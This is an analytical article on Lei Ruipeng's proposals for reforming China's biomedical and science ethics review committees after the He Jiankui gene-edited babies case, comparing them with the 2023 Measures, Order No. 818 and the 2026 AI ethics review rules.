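# Lei Ruipeng's proposals for reforming ethics review committees in China

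## Lei Ruipeng and the review system she wanted to change

Lei Ruipeng is a Chinese philosopher who works on bioethics. Since late 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had made the world's first gene-edited babies, she has argued, mostly with co-authors, that China's ethics review of research is too weak. That review starts with an ethics review committee, usually inside a hospital, university or company, which must approve research before it begins and monitor it once it is under way. Lei and her co-authors want committees that are fit to judge research, higher-level approval for risky work, and penalties with legal force. Chinese authorities rewrote many of the rules over the same years, most importantly in two sets of national Measures in 2023.

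Lei became a lecturer at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan in 2001 and a full professor there in 2015. By 2019 she was executive director of its bioethics centre. In 2023 she moved to the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC) in Chengdu. Her staff page there, UESTC's *Lei Ruipeng*, lists a fellowship of the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, and a place on a World Health Organization working group on the ethics of Covid-19. It also lists her as deputy director of Wuhan's medical ethics expert committee since 2018 and of Hubei province's since 2022. Provincial committees inspect and assess the committees of individual hospitals, so Lei has some inside experience of the system she writes about.

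### What a review committee does

When the gene-edited babies were born, the main rules on review were the Measures for Ethical Review of Biomedical Research Involving Humans (*涉及人的生物医学研究伦理审查办法*, the 2016 Measures), in force since December 2016. Issued by the health ministry, then called the National Health and Family Planning Commission, they cover the whole course of a review.

A lead researcher applies to the committee of the institution responsible for the project. The application must include the research plan, results from laboratory and animal work, the consent form, proof that the institutions involved are qualified, and a statement of funding sources. The committee reviews twelve listed points and a catch-all. These include whether the researchers have the necessary skills, whether the risk to participants is reasonable against the expected benefit, whether an ordinary person can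 understand the consent form, whether anyone has a conflict of interest, and whether the project risks a bad public reaction. Members with a stake in the project must step aside, and a decision needs the agreement of at least half of the full membership. The committee can approve the project, reject it, ask for changes, or suspend or end it, and must give reasons.

The committee continues to oversee a study after approving it. Before starting, the researcher enters the project and the committee's decision in a national information system for medical research. The researcher sends any change to the plan back to the committee and must promptly report serious harm to participants. At least two committee members carry out follow-up reviews to check whether the team is doing what the committee approved and whether the work should stop.

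The 2016 Measures made the institution responsible for all this. A hospital could not do research on humans without a committee, and it had three months to record its committee with its licensing authority. Recording (*bei'an*) means filing information with an authority that does not have to examine or approve it.

This procedure is fairly complete on paper, but the 2016 Measures applied only to medical and health institutions, which left out university laboratories. A committee facing an unusually risky project could ask the provincial expert committee for advice, but did not have to.

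### The forged approval

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. In November 2018 he announced that he had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places, on embryos that became twin girls, aiming to protect them from HIV. This was heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that later generations can inherit. Chinese regulations prohibited its use for reproduction.

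Investigators from Guangdong province concluded that He Jiankui had used a fake ethical review certificate to recruit eight couples, according to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). In each couple the man carried HIV. Because HIV carriers were not allowed to use assisted reproduction, other people took the blood tests in their place. The experiments ran from March 2017 to November 2018 and led to two pregnancies and three children.

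The certificate carried the name of Shenzhen HarmoniCare Women and Children's Hospital. The hospital's parent company told reporters that it suspected the signatures were forged and that the hospital's committee had not met on the matter, SABC News reported. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* reports both this account and He Jiankui's claim, in his own manuscript, that the committee approved the study in March 2017 after fully discussing its risks and benefits. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sent He to prison for illegal medical practice. It found that he had forged the review documents, according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019).

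The institutions around him had noticed little. Space Daily's *Gene edited babies and cloned monkeys China tests bioethics* reported that the university said he had been on unpaid leave since February 2018, and that the city's medical ethics authority found the hospital had never completed the required filing for its committee. China's Clinical Trial Registry did turn the experiment down, but much too late. Reporters from the magazine Caixin found, in Sixth Tone's *Scientist Dodged Questions on Ethics of Gene-Editing Experiment*, that the rejection came on 8 November 2018, with questions about the ethics review and the consent process still open. The registry's rules required an application before the first participant joined, but this one arrived only weeks before the announcement.

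The consent was also flawed. Lei and three colleagues argued in *Chinese Bioethicists Respond to the Case of He Jiankui* (2019) that it was invalid for three reasons: He Jiankui did not give the couples complete information, he had them sign a confidentiality agreement, and he promised each couple 280,000 yuan (about $40,000), which they considered an undue inducement. The official announcement of the findings had not mentioned consent. The consent form was 23 pages of technical language and, as *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* points out, left out a common way for couples with an HIV-positive partner to conceive.

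If the court was right, no committee reviewed the experiment, so better-trained members at HarmoniCare would have changed nothing. Nobody outside the hospital had checked that the approval was real. Lei's own writing is slightly inconsistent on this point. In *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, Liao, Ma and Lei (2023) report the forgery but later say the hospital approved the research, and they fault both the hospital and the university for lacking effective review. Their argument for stronger committees needs evidence beyond this case, and they offer some, mainly about small and private hospitals.

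The diagnosis that Lei wrote with Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, fits the facts better. Zhang and Lei (2023), in *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, write that He Jiankui got past four separate institutions, citing the Chinese news outlet The Paper, and that he exploited at least three weaknesses:

- The state pushed academics to work with industry and start private ventures, but neglected to build ethical oversight for those ventures.
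- Many bodies shared the governance of science, and institutions often had little idea what the others were doing.
- Regions and institutions differed widely in their capacity to oversee research and in their grasp of research ethics. Zhang and Lei's example is the consent form, which they compare to a business contract written to protect the researchers.

The first two are about research that no single committee sees in full, and the last is about the quality of review within an institution.

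### The commentary in Nature

Lei's best-known statement of what should change is *Reboot ethics governance in China* (2019), published in the journal Nature in May 2019. She was first author and wrote it with Xiaomei Zhai of Peking Union Medical College, Wei Zhu of Fudan University and Renzong Qiu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Two accounts from the time describe it in some detail: a summary by Lei's university's news service, Wang (2019), *Nature Publish Commentary on the Ethics Governance of Science and Technology*, and a report for the journal Science by the journalist Jon Cohen, *Chinese bioethicists call for ‘reboot’ of biomedical regulation*.

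The four authors blamed more than one rogue scientist. In the passages that Cohen quotes, they write that researchers in China increasingly work for fame and fortune, and that peer review, hiring and funding all over-reward whoever can claim to be first. Oversight, split among ministries, was "fragmented and hampered by staff incompetence or resistance". Wang adds the influence of commercial money, and lists six recommendations:

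1. Before work on technologies such as gene editing, stem cells and mitochondrial transfer goes ahead, government departments should write ethical norms and interim rules for it, with help from scientists and bioethicists.
2. A national register, open to the public, should hold the research plan, the ethics approval and basic facts about the researchers and institutions for every clinical trial of these technologies.
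3. The National Health Commission, the present health ministry, should supervise every gene-editing centre and fertility clinic in the country, public or private, and check trials' approvals and consent.
4. The national academies of sciences and of medical sciences should keep research institutions informed about rules, consent procedures and new developments, which would also help researchers to spot violations.
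5. The government should support bioethics training for students, researchers and the journalists who cover science.
6. The government should act against discrimination towards disabled people, including the view of a few scholars that some of them are "dysgenic".

None of the six, as Wang gives them, deals with who sits on a committee or how well it reviews. They mention the committee's approval as something for others to look up and verify. That was a sensible place to start after a forged certificate. Lei's proposals for the committees themselves are mostly in other texts.

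Lei and her co-authors also argued that the State Council, China's cabinet, should govern scientific research, rather than separate ministries. They called for "severe" penalties for researchers who break the rules. In He Jiankui's case, they proposed that international experts assess his data, and they drew up a plan to monitor the twins' health throughout their lives.

Foreign readers were impressed, mostly by the candour. Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, told Cohen that it was "rather remarkable" to see such a piece in so prominent a place, and Arthur Caplan of New York University called it "courageous". The editors of Scientific American, in *China Needs Stronger Ethical Safeguards in Biomedicine*, praised the piece's clarity and supported its general direction. None of these comments assessed whether a register or a State Council regulator would have stopped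 He Jiankui.

### "Ethics first"

The first recommendation is *lunli xianxing*, usually translated as "ethics first". In *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*, Zhai, Lei and Qiu (2019) explain that before anyone launches a project with an emerging biotechnology, there should be a broad inquiry into its ethics and a set of provisional regulations. They contrast this with the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which they describe as very permissive about experiments with new technology. They write that such an approach may be acceptable for familiar techniques, but not for ones whose risks could reach future generations.

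They did not think ordinary review was enough. A committee has to weigh risk against benefit and make sure that participants know what they are agreeing to. With an edited embryo, it is hard to tell whether the edit also changed other genes and almost impossible to know how it affects development. Waiting for the outcome may not help much either, because if the twins never catch HIV, nobody can be certain that the editing protected them. Without a reliable estimate of the risks, researchers cannot give parents adequate information, so the parents cannot give valid consent. Even a competent committee has little evidence for judging the first project of this kind.

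Zhai and colleagues accept that regulators who write rules before the experiments are just as ignorant as the committee, and conclude that the rules must be tentative and open to revision as knowledge grows. They also think that each technology needs its own rules, and that projects should go to provincial and national committees as well as the institution's own. This approach is slow, and keeping the rules up to date takes a lot of work, but it is not a ban. In their February 2019 response to the case, Lei and her colleagues supported a moratorium on heritable editing for reproduction but held that editing to prevent genetic disease should be permissible in principle.

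The phrase later entered national policy. The 2022 Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics list "ethics first" as the first governance requirement (Xinhua, *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》*, 2022). Their definition is looser than the 2019 one. It calls for prevention, governance at the source and attention to ethics throughout research and development, whereas Zhai, Lei and Qiu had required provisional rules to exist before any project began. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *“Ethics first” reform for medical research in China*, read the policy in the broad sense, as a shift from reacting to scandals towards anticipating them.

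### The rules that followed, and Lei's part in them

The main steps after the scandal were these:

- **July 2019:** A central reform committee approved the plan for a national science and technology ethics committee, according to China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会* (2019). Zhang and Lei date its founding to 2020.
- **March 2022:** The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council published the Opinions.
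- **February 2023:** The National Health Commission, the education and science ministries and the national administration for traditional Chinese medicine issued the Measures for Ethical Review of Life Science and Medical Research Involving Humans (the Life Sciences Measures). The text, the National Health Commission's *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法* (2023), extends to universities and research institutes, which the 2016 Measures had left out.
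- **September 2023:** Ten bodies led by the science ministry issued the trial Measures for Ethical Review of Science and Technology Activities (the Science and Technology Measures), which cover artificial intelligence as well as life science. They took effect on 1 December, as Li (2023), in *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D*, reported.
- **September 2025:** The State Council issued Order No. 818, a regulation on clinical research with new biomedical technologies and its translation into treatment. It has been in force since May 2026, according to Zhang (2026), in *Governing at speed*.

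UESTC credits the Nature commentary with proposing the concepts of "ethics first" and "science and technology ethics governance", and says the Opinions and other central documents adopted them. The documents do use the same terms, but that is weak evidence that the policy came from Lei, who developed the idea jointly with Zhai and Qiu. The National Health Commission had also published draft regulations on new biomedical technologies in February 2019, before the commentary appeared. Qiu did tell Cohen that health officials had in many cases accepted the bioethicists' suggestions on draft rules, though he did not say which ones.

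Her part in the Life Sciences Measures is better documented, though only by her own account. Zhang and Lei state that she gave "a series of expert consultations" while the Commission was drafting the Measures. They do not say what she advised or which of her points the drafters adopted. In the same essay, published within weeks of the Measures, they welcomed the wider scope but listed gaps, including that the new Measures did not directly address privately funded research.

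## Making committees independent, qualified and accredited

Lei's argument for stronger committees starts from a doubt that scientists can adequately regulate themselves. In their 2019 essay on the He Jiankui case, Zhai and colleagues call self-regulation "necessary but not sufficient". They argue that researchers focus more on innovation than on its social and ethical effects, and can't be expected to be experts in ethics as well. Researchers also have conflicts of interest, and they fool themselves as easily as anyone when fame and money are at stake. Zhai and colleagues therefore call for the government to have authority over research, alongside oversight by researchers, and for scholars in the humanities and social sciences and the public to have a say.

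This argument is about researchers, but much of it also applies to a committee inside a hospital or university, where many members are the researchers' colleagues. Writing about the committees themselves, Liao and colleagues describe superficial reviews and a lack of independence, particularly at small local and private medical institutions. Some members know too little to review a project thoroughly. Committees are often marginal in their institutions, which exposes them to pressure from researchers and others. In private hospitals, investors add to this pressure.

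Liao and colleagues cite one source for all this, an article in Chinese that Lei had co-written the year before. That article also faults committees for misunderstanding independence and for failing to examine conflicts of interest strictly. Liao and colleagues give no figures on committees, so the diagnosis needs support from elsewhere. Their view of self-regulation is also a little more favorable than that of the 2019 essay. They think most Chinese researchers are responsible, and that scientists' self-discipline is essential because official oversight always lags behind the science.

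### How good the committees were

The available surveys all predate the 2023 Measures, so they can test Lei's diagnosis but not the reforms.

In 2018 the China Association for Science and Technology, the national federation of scientific societies, surveyed 324 institutions. Zhang (2019) reported in *Ethics reviews need upgrade, experts say* that 87.5% of the medical and health institutions had a body overseeing ethics, compared with 17.6% of universities, 5.4% of research institutes and 1% of companies. These figures don't measure the quality of the committees. Xiaomei Zhai, Lei's frequent co-author, told the newspaper that many boards consisted of scholars with no professional training in bioethics, who might not be competent to review risky research.

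The association also questioned 12,332 scientists. Fewer than a quarter said they always considered research ethics when designing an experiment, and only 5% said they knew much about ethics rules other than those on academic honesty. These answers fairly directly support the claim that researchers lack ethics expertise.

Committee members seem to know more. *Analysis of ethical cognition state of members of Medical Ethic Committee* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2022) uses a 2020 Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences survey of a random sample of 11,164 medical researchers, 960 of whom sat on ethics committees. Among these members, more than 70% had a doctorate, 98.4% were familiar with the four basic principles of research ethics, and 90.0% understood the ethical review of biomedical research, though understanding differed significantly between types of institution. It is still slightly alarming that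 one member in ten did not understand the process they were responsible for. The sample consisted of medical researchers, so the results provide little information about the lawyers and lay people on committees. Familiarity with the principles also does not show that members would apply them against a colleague's wishes.

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2023) reached a harsher assessment in *Analysis of factors influencing the organizational capacity of Institutional Review Boards*. Between July 2020 and January 2022 they sent questionnaires to 550 committee chairs and administrators at top-grade public hospitals, and received usable data on 107 committees. They gave each committee one point for each of six conditions it met: members' ability, office resources, rules, review process, supervision and protection of participants' rights. Passing an outside assessment earned a seventh point. Only 29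 committees (27.1%) scored the four or more points needed to count as well built.

Membership was a particular weakness. To meet the standard for members' ability, a committee needed a reasonable mix of people, independent members and independent consultants. By the paper's tallies, only 27 of the 107 committees met this standard, including 18 of the 29 well-built committees and 9 of the 78 poor ones.

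The study has two serious limits. Only about a fifth of the people approached returned a valid questionnaire (the paper's 97.3% response rate is the share of returned questionnaires that were usable). The overall score is also the sum of the conditions, so the finding that low-scoring committees lack able members partly follows from how the score is calculated. The raw counts are more informative than the causal analysis, and they are worrying because top-grade hospitals should have the strongest committees in the country.

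People who work with the committees rate them more favourably. *Performance of IRBs in China* (2022) asked committee staff and researchers to score committees on a standard questionnaire. Committees scored well on keeping accurate records, having a diverse membership, putting the protection of participants first and respecting investigators. Respecting investigators does not show that a committee can refuse one. Researchers ranked diverse membership among the least important features of an ideal committee.

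There is decent evidence for Lei's claim about uneven capacity, but the evidence on independence is thinner and comes mostly from people describing the system. Lu and colleagues note that a considerable share of members are hospital employees, that many committees lack the basic funds to operate, and that the same project can pass one committee unchanged and fail at another. Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024), in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, write that committees often approve the paperwork for funding applications without a real review because the deadlines are strict, and that some projects never get one after winning the money.

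### What Lei and her co-authors proposed

Liao and colleagues expect most of the improvement to come from committees above the institutional level. They want provinces and cities to speed up the creation of regional ethics committees, which would train and assess the committees of institutions in their area, evaluate their work regularly and hold them to account. National working groups for each new technology would write and revise the guidelines that committees apply.

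Their other remedy is education. They would extend the training proposed in the Nature commentary for researchers and journalists to committee members, administrators and people in industry, and they ask for qualified teachers and proper textbooks. They also want universities to recognise the ethics of science and technology as a discipline, with its own undergraduate courses and graduate students. This would take years to produce results, but requiring every committee to have an ethicist does little good where there are none to appoint.

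They do not propose who should appoint a committee's members or pay for its work. This is a gap, because they believe committees give in to pressure from inside the institution, and better training does not remove that pressure. Regular outside evaluation might help if the evaluators look at decisions as well as procedures.

Neither their proposals nor the six recommendations in the Nature commentary include accreditation, a finding by an outside body that a committee meets set standards. Other Chinese scholars did call for it. Lu and colleagues searched leading Chinese journals for work on ethics committees and found many articles that recommended regional committees and stronger outside evaluation and certification.

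### What the 2023 Measures require

The Life Sciences Measures and the later text, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), have similar rules on committees:

| | Life Sciences Measures | Science and Technology Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Hospitals of the second grade and above, larger public health bodies, universities and research institutes that do such research (Art. 5) | Institutions, including companies, whose work in fields such as life science, medicine and AI touches ethically sensitive areas (Art. 4) |
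| Size | At least 7 (Art. 8) | At least 7 (Art. 7) |
| Expertise | Life science, medicine, bioethics, law (Art. 8) | The relevant science, ethics, law (Art. 7) |
| Outside members | Yes, but no minimum number (Art. 8) | Yes, but no minimum number (Art. 7) |
| Term | Up to 5 years, renewable (Art. 9) | Up to 5 years, renewable (Art. 7) |
| Quorum | No separate figure | 5 members, from the different categories (Art. 14) |
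| Votes needed | More than half of all members (Art. 22) | Two-thirds of those present (Art. 16) |
| Conflicts of interest | A management system (Art. 12); members with a conflict step aside (Art. 20) | A management system (Art. 6); members step aside under the rules (Art. 8) |
| Staff and money | The institution provides resources (Art. 6); inspectors check funds, staff and premises (Art. 39) | The institution provides staff, offices and funds (Art. 4) |
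| Training | Regular, no set hours (Art. 8); national and provincial expert committees train members (Art. 40) | Regular, no set hours (Art. 8); the committee organises it (Art. 5) |
| Filing | Within 3 months (Art. 13) | Within 30 days (Art. 43) |
| Accreditation | No provision | Encouraged (Art. 41) |

Both sets of Measures also require institutions to protect the committee's independence, and Article 30 of the Life Sciences Measures forbids anyone to interfere in a review or its outcome.

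The difference between the two voting rules grows with the size of the committee. In a committee of seven, approval takes at least four votes under either rule (more than half of seven, or two-thirds of the five who must attend). In a committee of fifteen, the Life Sciences Measures require eight votes, while under the Science and Technology Measures a meeting of five can still approve a project with four. Zhou and colleagues explain the looser rule as a concession to small institutions and to those that have only just set up a committee, but it helps large committees most. Hospitals can probably keep to the stricter rule, because Article 54 of the Science and Technology Measures gives priority to a sector's own special rules if they fit the spirit of the Measures.

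Filing is not a test of quality under either text. Under the Life Sciences Measures, hospitals still file with their licensing authority, and other institutions file with the department above them. They submit the members' names and careers, the committee's charter and its working rules. The committee then reports on its work by 31 March each year. The Science and Technology Measures use the word "registration" (*dengji*) for entering much the same information on a national platform. Inspections may follow, and Article 39 of the Life Sciences Measures lists what inspectors should check, including money, staff, conflict-of-interest rules and members' training.

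### A committee that follows every rule

Imagine a large hospital whose committee has seven members: a cardiologist, an oncologist, a geneticist, a pharmacist, a bioethicist, the hospital's lawyer and a retired schoolteacher. Three are women. Everyone except the teacher works for the hospital. Under the Life Sciences Measures, the check goes as follows:

- **Membership (Art. 8).** Seven people is the minimum. The committee has life science, medicine, bioethics and law, both sexes, and one person from outside. It passes.
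- **Training (Art. 8).** Members attend a one-day course each year. The rule asks for regular training, so this passes too.
- **Chair (Art. 9).** The members elect the cardiologist and the hospital appoints her, as the article provides.
- **Resources (Arts. 6 and 39).** The hospital pays for a secretary, an office and the running costs.
- **Conflicts (Arts. 12 and 20).** There is a written policy, and members step aside from their own projects.
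- **Filing (Art. 13).** The hospital recorded the committee in its second month.
- **Voting (Art. 22).** Approvals need four votes, and the minutes record any dissent in detail.

Now the hospital's leaders want a trial of a new cell therapy, which they hope will make the hospital famous. Nobody on the committee belongs to the research team or owns shares in the product, so on the usual reading nobody has to step aside. But six of the seven members depend on the hospital for their salary and promotion. The teacher can have her objection recorded, but the other six can easily supply the four votes needed to approve the trial.

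The ban on interference would cover a director who telephoned the chair to demand an approval, but it does much less for members who fear, without any threat, that the hospital will replace them if they refuse one. Article 11 puts the committee under the hospital's management, and Article 41 lets the hospital change the committee or its members as needed after assessing its work. Terms last at most five years, and no rule requires the hospital to explain why it did not renew one.

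The committee may still reject a bad trial, since many employees tell their employers unwelcome things, but compliance with the Measures gives an outsider little reason to be confident that it will. A minimum share of outside members, protection against removal or a budget from another source would help more than a longer training course, and neither set of Measures includes any of these. Zhang Weizhong and Zhu Qiang, two hospital-based authors, proposed in 2024 that the committee's office should have its own administrative standing, and that large hospitals should have several committees, independent of each other, for different specialties. Separate standing would free the office from, say, the research department, but the hospital would still pay for it.

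### Accreditation so far

An accreditor could in principle check for these weaknesses. Under Article 41 of the Science and Technology Measures, the state "shall promote" a certification mechanism for committees, and institutions are encouraged to seek certification. But the article names no certifier, standard or start date. It also attaches no consequence to being uncertified, so an uncertified committee can review the same projects as a certified one.

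According to Zhou and colleagues, several forms of certification, both Chinese and international, already existed for medical committees. In 2024 they argued that a uniform standard and an official procedure would improve the quality of review, which suggests that neither was in place several months after the Measures took effect. It is unclear whether the state scheme has started since then.

Possible standards for accrediting committees are easier to find than a body to certify them. In June 2023 the office of the National Health Commission's medical ethics expert committee and the Chinese Hospital Association issued a guideline on building clinical research ethics committees, with chapters on their organisation, powers and methods of review. Shenzhen, the city where He Jiankui worked, has a local standard for ethics review, the latest version of which came into force in November 2024.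 Neither document is a national accreditation standard, but either could be a starting point for one.

If the accreditation standard covers only the committee's size, charter and training records, the imaginary hospital above will get its certificate. To learn anything about independence, the accreditor would have to read the minutes, see how often the committee refuses or changes projects that the hospital's leaders favour, and ask former members why they left.

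### Institutions too small for a good committee

One objection to stricter standards is that many institutions could not meet them. A small research institute or an AI start-up will struggle to find an ethicist, a lawyer and enough trained reviewers, and a committee that meets twice a year gets little practice. Zhou and colleagues agree that this is a problem for small institutes and companies, and suggest that provincial authorities find out which institutes need help and set up regional committees to review for them.

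Article 14 of the Life Sciences Measures already allows an institution that has no committee, or whose committee is not capable of the work, to delegate the review in writing to another institution's committee or to a regional one. A hospital must choose either a regional committee or the committee of a hospital of at least its own grade. The committee that takes on the review must also follow the research afterwards. Article 13 of the Science and Technology Measures makes delegation compulsory in these circumstances and extends this requirement to people who belong to no institution. Zhou and colleagues point out that no one has fully worked out how to monitor such people's research.

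Delegation is a good answer to the staffing objection, and a regional committee can also be more independent, because its members need not work for the institution under review. *A study on the normative path of ethics review in China* (2023) describes a system in which regional committees, unlike national and provincial ones, review for those without the capacity. Regional centres are at an early stage. *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China* (2025) lists Sichuan, Shandong, Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing among the places that have explored them, and welcomes their financial independence from the institutions they review. It also proposes a searchable national record of review outcomes, so that committees can see how others decided.

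Delegation under the Measures has some problems. An institution largely decides for itself whether its committee is good enough, and a weak committee may not recognize its own weakness. The institution can also choose which outside committee to approach, and might prefer a lenient one. Most importantly, delegation is for institutions that lack a capable committee, so an ambitious hospital with seven qualified members and complete paperwork can go on reviewing its own ordinary research, though its committee's independence may be just as doubtful as a small clinic's.

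## Getting risky research to the right reviewers and following it afterwards

Zhai, Lei and their colleagues proposed three levels of review for the riskiest research in a 2019 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, an American policy journal. Scientists would submit any project involving an emerging biotechnology to their institution's committee, a provincial or municipal committee and a national committee, and all three would have to approve it before work began. China already had national and provincial expert committees, but under the 2016 Measures they were to advise, guide and inspect, not approve individual projects.

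The essay calls for caution with these technologies for three reasons. First, their risks are extraordinary and can affect future generations or whole populations. Synthetic biology could help meet needs for food, fuel and medicine, but it could also produce a vaccine-resistant virus that causes a pandemic on the scale of 1918. Second, their effects are uncertain. For example, nobody can predict everything that changing an embryo's genome will do. Third, they raise unprecedented ethical questions. When medical artificial intelligence makes predictions from data sorted by race, gender or income, for example, it can carry racist or sexist assumptions into health care.

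The strongest argument for higher review is risk. If a project could harm people who have nothing to do with the hospital, a committee that the hospital appoints and pays is the wrong body to accept that risk for them. Uncertainty is a weaker reason, because a national committee has no more data on an untried edit than a local committee has, though it can call on the country's few specialists and compare similar projects. The essay does not explain what each committee would examine that the previous one had not.

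Zhai told China Daily's Zhang Zhihao in February 2019 that she supported multi-tier review, but that scientists had debated it for some time without reaching a consensus. Another expert in the same article was sure that it would have prevented He Jiankui's experiment, because national approval would have been almost impossible to get. That claim is too confident, because extra committees can stop only people who apply to them, and the court found that He had forged the one approval he needed. A national approval would be harder to fake than a hospital's only if clinics could look it up.

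### The register and the inspections

The public register proposed in the Nature commentary would have given clinics that place. In Wang's summary, the government would also set up a "strict access system", which suggests that researchers would have to meet conditions before starting, not just submit a form. All staff at the gene-editing centres and fertility clinics that the National Health Commission supervises would train in research and clinical ethics.

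The fertility clinics matter most here because an edited embryo cannot become a child until someone transfers it to a womb. Inspecting clinics could therefore catch a team that never applied to any committee. Zhai and colleagues also wanted an earlier warning, so they recommend that scientists publish early-stage and negative results. He Jiankui said that he had done countless animal experiments, but he never published them. Zhai and colleagues write that if he had, others would have known to watch where his research was heading.

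### Expert re-review

The Science and Technology Measures of 2023 added a second review for listed high-risk work. It runs as follows:

1. The institution's committee decides whether the project is on the list (Art. 5) and carries out a preliminary review.
2. If the project passes, the institution applies to the provincial authority or the responsible national ministry for expert re-review (Art. 26).
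3. That authority appoints at least five experts, including leading scientists in the field and specialists in ethics and law. Members of the original committee cannot take part (Art. 28).
4. The panel checks whether the committee's opinion complies with the rules and assesses the risks fully and reasonably (Art. 29). It approves or disapproves by two-thirds of all its members, usually within 30 days (Arts. 30 and 31).
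5. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the panel's opinion (Art. 32).

The panel's refusal is binding in practice, because Article 47 makes it a violation to carry out listed work that has not passed re-review. But a listed project gets only one outside review, whereas Zhai and colleagues wanted two, and no national committee has to see it. The panel also starts from the committee's opinion instead of reviewing the project afresh. The weakest point is probably the first step, when the committee decides whether a project is on the list. Nobody has to confirm that decision, so if the committee wrongly decides that a project is not listed, it reviews the project alone.

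The list has seven items:

1. Creating new species that could greatly affect human life and health, values or the environment.
2. Putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing them into individuals in an animal's womb.
3. Basic research that alters the nuclear genetic material, or the laws of inheritance, of human eggs, sperm, fertilised eggs or embryos before implantation.
4. Clinical research on invasive brain-computer interfaces for neurological and mental illness.
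5. Developing human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.
6. Developing algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness.
7. Developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

This list is narrower than Lei and her co-authors had in mind. According to Scientific American, the Nature commentary also sought codes of conduct for nanotechnology and for xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal tissue or organs into people. Neither is on the list as such. Mitochondrial transfer, which replaces faulty DNA outside the cell nucleus, could fall under item 3, depending on how a committee reads "the laws of inheritance". The science ministry can change the list as needed.

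### What the AI measures changed

The last three items involve AI. In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft for this field, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The ministry and nine other departments have since finalised it. The final text is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect on issue, and the ministry announced it on 3 April, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported.

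Article 9 of China's new measures on AI ethics review refers back to the 2023 rule, which requires an ethics committee only where research touches ethically sensitive areas. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) overstates this requirement by applying it to every university, institute and company developing AI. Committees that review AI must now include experts in AI technology and its applications as well as in ethics and law.

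Under Article 15 they also consider more specific questions, including how the developers chose the training data, what they did to prevent discrimination, whether the system copes with extreme situations, whether users can intervene in it, and whether logs make its workings traceable. The 2019 essay raised the same concern about bias. But a biased diagnostic tool that leaves the decision to a doctor would probably not count as highly autonomous, so it might get only the ordinary review.

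The biggest practical change is that provincial authorities and ministries may set up specialised service centres to review AI projects for institutions with no committee or a weak one. People with no institution must use a centre. The centres should help small companies. The authorities can also entrust expert re-review to a centre, but Article 11 forbids a centre to do both the initial review and the re-review of the same project. The arrangements are still at an early stage. In May 2026 the ministry started a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

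The AI measures provide for a separate list of research that needs expert re-review, and China Electronics News gives its categories as the same three as in 2023. Article 26 lets developers skip re-review if their AI is already subject to registration, filing or approval, for example under the rules on recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and if that regulation includes ethical compliance. The 2023 rule had a similar exception but named only administrative approval and "other" regulatory measures, whereas a filing may now be enough. The measures do not specify which filings involve a real ethics check, and a filing without one would be a poor substitute for review by five outside experts.

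### Following the research

Both sets of 2023 Measures generally require the committee to review approved projects again at least every 12 months. The Science and Technology Measures shorten this interval to six months for listed projects. If the risks of a listed project change significantly, it must go through the whole process again, including expert review.

Under the Life Sciences Measures, researchers report progress, departures from the plan and serious harm, and the committee reviews their reports (Art. 25). Two members can do this review under a simplified procedure (Art. 31). Neither article requires anyone to visit the laboratory or speak to participants. This follow-up works fairly well when honest researchers run into trouble, but a team that wants to hide a change of plan can leave it out of its reports.

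The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), Order No. 818, adds further rules for new medical techniques that work on human cells or molecules and have not yet been used in ordinary treatment in China. Hospitals must report regularly to the national health ministry during a study, monitor participants afterwards, and keep records for 30 years, or permanently if the research involves offspring. Local health officials can enter research sites, copy medical records and seal equipment. These powers partly provide the inspections that Lei and her co-authors wanted. The rule on offspring fits their concern for the twins' lifelong health, although the regulation sets no period for monitoring participants.

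### Recording is not registration

Zhang and Lei's 2023 essay makes two criticisms of how the Life Sciences Measures deal with research that might escape proper scrutiny. The more important one concerns the national database in which institutions and researchers must record their studies. Recording (*bei'an*) does not require an authority to review and approve the entry, as registration in Lei's sense does. A database that nobody examines does little to prevent misconduct. Zhang and Lei say that He Jiankui had submitted a record of his research and that no authority reviewed it. If they mean the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry, this is not quite right, since the registry did query and reject his entry, though too late to prevent anything.

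The database is somewhat better than their criticism implies. Article 24 of the Life Sciences Measures requires the researcher, the committee and the institution to each upload their information before the study starts. If someone forged the committee's approval, the committee's entry would therefore be missing. But somebody would still have to notice, and Article 24 doesn't assign anyone to compare the entries before the first participant joins.

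Under the Science and Technology Measures, institutions enter listed projects on the national platform within 30 days of approval, along with the plan and the results of both reviews. The Measures call this registration, but by Lei's definition it is still recording, because the Chinese text doesn't mention anyone checking the entries or the public having access to them.

Order No. 818 comes closer to what she wanted, even though it keeps the word *bei'an*. The hospital must send the health ministry the protocol, the review opinions, the consent form and proof of funding within five working days of approving the study. The ministry has specialist bodies evaluate the study and publishes basic information about it. The ministry can suspend the study or require changes, and must end it if the evaluation finds major ethical risks.

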